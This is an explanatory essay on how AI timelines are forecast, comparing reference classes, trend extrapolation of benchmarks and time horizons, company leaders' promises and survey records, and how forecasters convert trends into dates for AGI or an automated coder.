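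A forecaster who ignored promises could have used a performance trend. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the human driver has to take over. Waymo reported about 1,200 miles between takeovers in 2015 and about 30,000 in 2020, so the distance doubled roughly every 13 months. The measure is crude because companies decide which takeovers count and can choose easier roads.

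The forecaster would also have needed to choose how rare takeovers must be before a driverless service could open. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. For takeovers to become that rare, the miles between them would have had to double four more times, which would have taken until late 2024 even if the trend had held perfectly. That forecast would have been four years too late for the first driverless service, which Waymo opened to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Waymo could open before takeovers were as rare as crashes because most takeovers don't prevent a crash.

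The adoption milestone is different again, because forecasting it takes data on rides, fleets and permits as well as on safety. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a LEAP question asking when self-driving cars will account for 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride, and better driving software alone won't fix that.

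These cars can affect jobs well before any of them dominates the market. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that these drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though other causes may have contributed. Someone asking when AI will "automate driving" could mean the first ride without a driver, the first drop in drivers' pay, or the last driver's retirement, and these may be decades apart.

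### AGI as an ambitious research goal

A forecaster can also set aside both plans and trends and ask how often people achieve goals as ambitious as AGI. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet.

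The simplest version treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

*k* ÷ (X − 1 + *n* + *k*).

Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula, starts with a first-year chance of one half, so X is 2. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 16 ÷ 81 chance, or about 20 percent, of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI had even odds of arriving within a year.

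He chose X by looking at other cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. They led him to a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was

16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4 percent.

He got higher figures when he measured trials by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of by years, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and plausible choices gave anything from 1 to 18 percent.

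Davidson also tried treating AGI as several goals that researchers must all achieve. This lowers the chance of success in the early decades, because AGI arrives only when the last goal is achieved. It made little difference to his figure for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already achieved.

A machine that could do nearly all human mental work would have looked ambitious even in 1956, so Davidson can call AGI ambitious without relying on the 65 years of work that haven't produced it. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum discussion of his work, suspected him of counting those years twice, once in judging AGI highly ambitious and again in the formula. The objection would be right if Davidson's classes depended on how long AGI had taken.

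A more serious limitation is that the person in isolation never learns about progress in AI. Rerunning the 1-in-300 version in December 2026, with 70 failed years and 10 to go, gives about a 2.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036. That chance has fallen since 2021, although AI systems have improved enormously, because the formula's only new input is another six years without AGI. Davidson meant his result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and using it as a final answer ignores almost everything that has happened in AI.

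A schedule correction doesn't apply here either, because there is no optimistic plan to correct. The yearly chance of success comes from a reference class that should include ambitious goals that researchers reached late or never.

### AGI as the latest in a line of predictions

In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for past AGI predictions and found the record less clear than commonly believed. Some of those predictions were wrong, and many people conclude from this that current ones are also too early.

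Some early forecasters really were optimistic. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. By 1962 he expected machines to start improving themselves explosively around 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24 in eight years.

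Other famous examples are weaker. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting AGI as people now understand it. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains many other errors.

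Experts as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Excitement in the 1980s was mostly about programs for narrow commercial uses.

Muehlhauser also distrusted the standard collection of 65 past forecasts. About 70 percent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled it had ties to some of those futurists and might have found quite different forecasts in other circles.

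The collection mixes methods, which is the main problem for the argument about late projects. Good was guessing, while the only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 extended trends in computing power to an estimate of the human brain's. Even these depended on a conversion step, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program. A forecaster could learn from the average error over the whole collection that AGI predictions deserve suspicion, but not how far to move a date derived from time horizons.

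### When a question fits two classes

Sometimes different reference classes fit different parts of the time until AGI. The forecaster should then split the question and use each class only for its own part. For example, if a definition of AGI requires a commercial product, the forecaster might use a trend for the ability, a schedule for the launch and adoption data for the sales.

Splitting a question into parts doesn't help when the classes are rival descriptions of the whole event. AGI by 2036 can be described as the next point on a curve or as an ambitious goal that decades of work haven't achieved. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed AGI forecasts for Epoch AI and rated Davidson's model the best of those that take the outside view. The models based on the details of AI gave earlier dates, so choosing one class and ignoring the other determines much of the forecast.

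Davidson's own solution for competing versions of his model was to give each a starting weight and then shift weight toward those that had made the actual record more likely. The same method works for rival classes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a trend, which implies a 50 percent chance of AGI by June 2029, and to a slower view, which implies 5 percent. Her overall chance is 27.5 percent. She then checks what each would have predicted about something that has already happened, such as AI systems completing week-long tasks by the autumn of 2026. If the trend gave that a 40 percent chance and the slower view only 10, the trend's weight rises to

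(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80 percent,

and her chance of AGI by June 2029 rises to 41 percent. All of these numbers are invented, and the starting weights remain a matter of judgment. She should also average the probabilities, not the dates. If one class points to 2029 and the other to 2060, the midpoint is late 2044, a year that neither class gives her any particular reason to expect.

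## How have the two kinds of AI forecast turned out?

By December 2026, enough forecasts of both kinds had come due to compare their records. Leaders of AI companies mostly named dates that were too early, much as project planners do. People who forecast benchmark scores erred in both directions, but their biggest errors were underestimates.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). A forecaster would treat both dates as project schedules because each goal requires one named company to deliver a product by a stated month.

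OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the earlier goal, "according to our measurements". Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If one accepts that description, OpenAI met its 11-month schedule.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing supply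 had grown too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's data on completed tasks come closer to measuring what the definition requires. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. An intern works under direction, so none of this contradicts the claim. However, Altman's October sentence set no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell what result would have counted as a failure.

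Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’ and Graded Its Own* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI may have judged itself fairly, but a reviewer collecting past projects to estimate overruns should hesitate to record this one as finished on schedule (a ratio of 1.0), because nobody outside the company had an independent basis for recording a different figure.

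The March 2028 goal is still open. OpenAI describes it as an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and reported "strong progress" in September.

### Promises by company leaders

Other deadlines passed without the predicted result. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored this as false in the relevant sense by September 2025. She didn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure, so someone who counted lines might have scored it differently.

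Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor judged that mostly false. During 2025, Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "next year for sure". That set his deadline at the end of 2026, about a year later than before.

Victor Taelin's promise was easier to check. In 2024 he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. HOC missed that deadline, and in 2025 he wrote that AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

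AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Some of the boldest forecasts are only now reaching their target dates. In 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. That is one to three times as long as promised, a range that includes many ordinary project overruns. But this is a rule of thumb, and Todd doesn't list the promises needed to calculate a typical delay.

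His rule also leaves open whether the delay grows with how far ahead the promise is made. Altman announced the March 2028 goal 29 months ahead. If leaders' dates slip by up to a year however far off they are, the researcher should arrive by March 2029. If the time to those dates stretches by a factor of up to three, it could take until January 2033. We can't tell which is right from promises about the next six months.

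Few of these statements were strictly project schedules. Taelin and Altman named a company that had to deliver something, but Musk's prediction didn't depend on any particular team, and Amodei's was about code in general. The results are better evidence that company leaders tend to predict dates that are too early than that AI projects overrun by some known amount.

### A tournament from 2022

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, with questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. Four were about AI benchmarks, and the forecasters had thought the actual outcomes unlikely:

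| Test | Probability experts gave to the outcome | Probability superforecasters gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. They thought it would take about eight years, and it took about three.

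The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. So the forecasters didn't underestimate every technology. Carbon capture requires financing and building plants, so it resembles a set of projects much more than a benchmark score does. That may explain the difference, but two climate questions are too few to be sure.

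Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the group's median showed no clear advantage over it. Many of the questions were easy to predict by extending the trend because they concerned quantities that change slowly.

### What forecasters expected for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of the AI Digest, which organized it. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The respondents were therefore more bullish than most forecasters.

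| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
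| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting levels include OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores the organizers added several weeks after the survey opened.

Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores. Some expected high scores because AI companies worked hard to do well on the test, and others because scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were reasonable, and it can't fully explain why scores fell short. Flawed questions probably didn't cap scores at 80 percent, since models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems.

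Forecasters made the opposite mistake on Cybench and guessed too low. Epoch AI's best guess, based on the few dozen people who explained their answers, is that some went by how hard the test felt instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

These five benchmarks allow a rough test of the schedule correction. Suppose a reviewer had told the forecasters that everything takes one and a half times as long as people expect. By the end of 2025 they would then have expected only two-thirds of the progress in their original forecasts. For SWE-bench, that gives

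71.7 + ⅔ × (88 − 71.7) ≈ 82.6 percent,

which is much closer to the actual 80.9. But the same correction lowers the FrontierMath forecast from 40 to about 35 percent, when the result was 40.7, and the Cybench forecast from 62 to 53, when the result was 82. The forecasts for RE-Bench and OSWorld also get worse. The correction improves one forecast and spoils four. This treats progress as even through the year, which is crude, but a more careful version wouldn't rescue a correction that moves Cybench in the wrong direction.

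The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow by a factor of two to three per year, and they started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Forecasters can also extend a trend too steeply. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7 percent from 15 people, but the best score was 40.7 percent. Taylor lists a prediction of 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score was 37.2 percent.

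### What forecasters expected for 2026

In 2026, by contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. In a survey that opened on April 20, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, while people were still answering, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

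With 255 days left in the year, METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 would have given

1.5 × 2^(255 ÷ 196) ≈ 3.7 hours,

and its doubling time for models since 2023 would have given

1.5 × 2^(255 ÷ 131) ≈ 5.8 hours.

All three medians were below even the slower projection. Todd, a panelist, predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

Cotra had to correct herself sooner. On January 14 she forecast a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she had raised her forecast slightly in case the recent, faster pace continued. A doubling time of 131 days would have implied about 42 hours.

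In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, already half of her forecast for December. She didn't take the number literally because the range around it was wide. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March 5 she thought her forecast of 24 hours was no longer plausible and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

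For Cotra's new guess to be right, the time horizon would have to grow from 12 hours in early February to 100 by the end of December. That means doubling about every three and a half months, faster than the 4.3 months METR found for models since 2023. The working-week result reported for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn had already reached the top of her January range, but it doesn't show whether the new guess will be right. Cotra doubted that METR would be able to build tasks long enough to check.

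### Halfway between two trends

Todd's forecasts are useful because he explained what went wrong with them. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most people's.

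He blames much of this on how he combined two trends. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last or progress would slow to its older pace. He often forecast about halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He thinks he also underestimated the chance that it would speed up further.

If a new, faster trend continues, a forecast halfway between it and the old trend falls further behind each year. Suppose an ability doubled every seven months on the old trend and doubles every four months on the new one. Over two years, the old trend gives 3.4 doublings and the new one gives 6. A forecaster who averages the two expects 4.7 doublings, or about 26-fold growth, but the new trend gives 64-fold growth. The forecast would be too low by a factor of about 1.6 after one year and about 2.5 after two.

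Todd was unsure, so taking the middle was reasonable. If progress had slowed again, his forecast would have been too high by a similar factor. But he could have expressed his uncertainty better by weighting each trend separately, as with rival reference classes. Project delays did not cause the error, and allowing extra time for them would have made it larger.

Todd also misread scores. He later realized that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, since both are doublings. A score can't double once it passes 50 percent, so near the top it makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds, as with the share of work done by AI.

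Even then, the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. From o3's 24 percent, the odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath roughly doubled during 2025, and nine more months at that pace would have given a score of 55 percent by September 2026. But the best score just before o3 was 2 percent. Measured from there, the odds grew about 34 times in roughly a year, and the same extension would have given about 90 percent. The actual score was 94 percent. A forecaster who dismissed o3's jump as a one-time event could have extended the trend and still forecast far too low a score.

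Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterward. He may since have overcorrected on revenue, as he now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading companies at the end of 2026 might be too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

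### AI 2027, a scenario with trends inside it

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The story follows an imaginary company whose AI takes over coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It also gives figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way. A forecaster could criticize the story as an optimistic plan or the figures as steep trends.

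Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, worked out how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario has something taking 12 months and it really takes 16, the pace is

12 ÷ 16 = 75 percent.

In February 2026, the overall pace of events was estimated at about 65 percent of the scenario's, which means they take about 1.5 times as long. A later note raised the estimate to about 75 percent, or about 1.3 times as long, based on a preliminary analysis of data up to July. Todd quotes a still later estimate of 70 to 90 percent.

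The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies reached that level in the scenario. But its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, according to Todd, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's largest company.

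Progress on time horizons was at 104 percent of the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace of the curve they originally published, which was too steep because of an error. The overall result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered that a worse measure.

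A pace of 65 percent happens to match the hypothetical reviewer's correction of one and a half times, but part of the gap has simpler causes than the planning fallacy. The scenario describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, not their median forecast, so they should have expected reality to run somewhat slower. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, which put that part of the scenario behind from the start even though nothing had been delayed.

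Like OpenAI, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, but they had published their numbers in advance, so anyone can repeat the grading and disagree with it.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054, some 29 years after the survey. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formal validation could take several years.

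Other forecasters did only slightly better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027. One enthusiast in Taylor's collection gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025. None did, but if the September result holds, his date was off by less than a year.

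This question had no trend to extend, because a famous problem is either solved or unsolved, with no partial scores that rise toward a solution. Scores on FrontierMath did rise, but its problems have known answers. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and before 2026 he had little data to measure it. Epoch AI piloted *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, only after AI had started to solve some lesser-known open questions.

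The researchers also didn't have a plan with steps. They were judging how hard the problem was, probably with mathematicians' long failure to solve it in mind. Adding time because projects tend to run late would have made the 2054 forecast even less accurate, and a trend in benchmark scores would have helped only someone willing to guess what score would correspond to a new discovery.

### How much these records can show

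These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on the same underlying ability, so one year of fast AI progress can make many cautious forecasts wrong at once. The forecasters also overlap. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, and Todd's forecasts for the LEAP panel appear both in its results and in his own review.

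Nearly all of the trend forecasts also came due during a single period of faster progress. Forecasters who expected a return to the older pace were bound to look bad, and those who expected the faster pace will too if progress slows. An earlier survey was more accurate. In 2016, 352 AI experts gave dates for 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that on the whole they had got it "just right". Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, found that progress in language models then surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Experts therefore don't underestimate AI consistently enough for a forecaster to apply a standard correction.

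The leaders' record has a different weakness because people remember bold claims. Taylor found that most of the predictions she scored for 2025 overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive things. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. A company that met an internal deadline without announcing it wouldn't appear in either collection. Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question, so any difference between leaders' promises and survey medians partly reflects how the forecasts were chosen.

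Whether a forecast was right can also depend on how its terms are defined. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 12-hour result made him right by February if succeeding half the time is enough, but the best result METR had reported by early May for an 80 percent success rate was about three hours.

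Accuracy over a year or two may also be weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was not clearly related to their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later.

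## How do forecasters get from a benchmark trend to a date for AGI?

Two forecasters can predict next year's benchmark scores equally well and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because each also has to judge what score would correspond to AGI. This judgment is called the conversion step, and it usually has much less evidence behind it than the trend does.

### What a higher threshold costs

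Raising the required time horizon tenfold adds

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings,

which take about 14 months at 4.3 months each. The cost is the same whether the threshold rises from a month to ten months or from a year to ten years, provided that later doublings take as long as earlier ones. Fithian gives this some support. Outside the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length, though only up to the longest tasks in the set.

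*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, uses two very different thresholds for a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Both forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon at 80 percent reliability and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic required a horizon of about 250 hours, or a month and a half of working time, while Eli Lifland required 20,000 hours, or ten years. With steady doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 45 months and Lifland's in 73.

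Lifland thought a coder would only need to handle six-month projects, if these were real work timed with the best engineers under strong incentives. He raised the threshold to ten years because METR's tasks and timings differ from those conditions. This 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months to the forecast. He was very unsure of the threshold, and his 80 percent range ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span that would take about five years of doublings to cover.

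Even so, both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method, because they expected AI to speed up AI research and gave a 40 to 45 percent chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, Lifland's 16 doublings take about 37 months instead of 73, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 45. Raising the threshold from ten years to a hundred adds only two or three months.

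So the choice of threshold hardly changes the forecast date on a curve that bends upward this sharply, though it changes the date a lot on a steady exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for thinking the trend might bend upward. The first was that METR had found faster doubling since 2024, though from few models. The second was that, for people, a two-month task seems only a little harder than a one-month task, which they acknowledged might not hold for AI.

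### Seven gaps

Lifland put more weight on another method, which he and Jurkovic called benchmarks and gaps. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. The curve reached 1.5, roughly what the best human would average, in 2026. They then listed what a system with that score would still lack and estimated how many months each item would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

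| What the system still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
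| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A simulation then shortened these totals to account for AI speeding up research along the way. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Much of this looks like a project plan. The steps come in a fixed order, each harder than the last, and the forecaster adds up their durations. The forecast can also go wrong as plans do, by leaving steps out. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that the method has a poor record because people find more gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. Another person replied that it had been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI nowhere near AGI, but agreed that chess, which people once thought would require AGI, was a warning.

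But a schedule correction should apply to only part of the list. No particular company has to carry out the steps, and Lifland and Jurkovic had trend data for two of the largest, task length and cost, which make up 24.9 of Lifland's 42.5 months. Those trends already include past delays, so lengthening the two steps because projects run late would count the same delays twice.

The remaining items are mostly judgment. Four named items add up to 12.1 months, and the "anything else" line brings the total to 17.6 months, or 1.45 times as much. If that line is an allowance for trouble with the other four, Lifland had already applied almost exactly the correction that the hypothetical reviewer wanted. It is hard to say whether the allowance is large enough, since nobody has a table comparing how long such gaps took with earlier estimates.

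In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods after criticism. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on benchmarks and gaps. The largest change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the time-horizon median and 8 months to the other. Both medians moved later even though AI hadn't slowed down and he hadn't raised the threshold.

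### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced these methods in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for software improvements. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then converts that horizon into a required amount of effective compute and simulates when a company will reach that amount.

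An Automated Coder isn't AGI either, because the group uses "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To estimate when AGI will arrive, the model simulates how much faster AI research would go once AI does the coding, and later the research too. This simulation is a second conversion step in the forecast, and most of it isn't based on a measured data series.

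In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) moved their dates for the Automated Coder earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he changed two important inputs. He cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's revised measurements and the horizons of new models. He also cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

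The formula for counting doublings can separate the two changes. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, with a working year of 2,000 hours, the waits are:

| Inputs | Doubling time | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 68 months |
| New trend only | 4 months | 3 years | 12.3 | 49 months |
| New threshold only | 5.5 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 59 months |
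| Both new | 4 months | 1 year | 10.7 | 43 months |

These waits are longer than Kokotajlo's because doublings can speed up in the full model, but they show roughly how much each change contributes. The change in trend accounts for 16 to 18 of the 25 months saved and the change in threshold for 6 to 9, depending on which is applied first. Lifland's median moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030. He had cut his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update includes no new threshold for him.

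The change to the doubling time deserves more trust than the change to the threshold, because anyone can check the doubling time against METR's data. The new threshold is based on one experienced forecaster's impression of how capable one model was, and he could as easily have set it at two years as at one.

### Coding speed and revenue

By August, the group had become unsure what time-horizon threshold corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does, and had added two other measures (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

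Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at 5 months and the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists at 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

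which gives May 2028.

Forecasting from uplift takes less guesswork about the threshold. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 instead of 20, and using that figure would add only three and a half months. But nobody knows the current uplift very well. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own average at 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027. The group's forecast now depends on an uncertain starting point instead of an uncertain threshold, although researchers can at least run more studies of current uplift.

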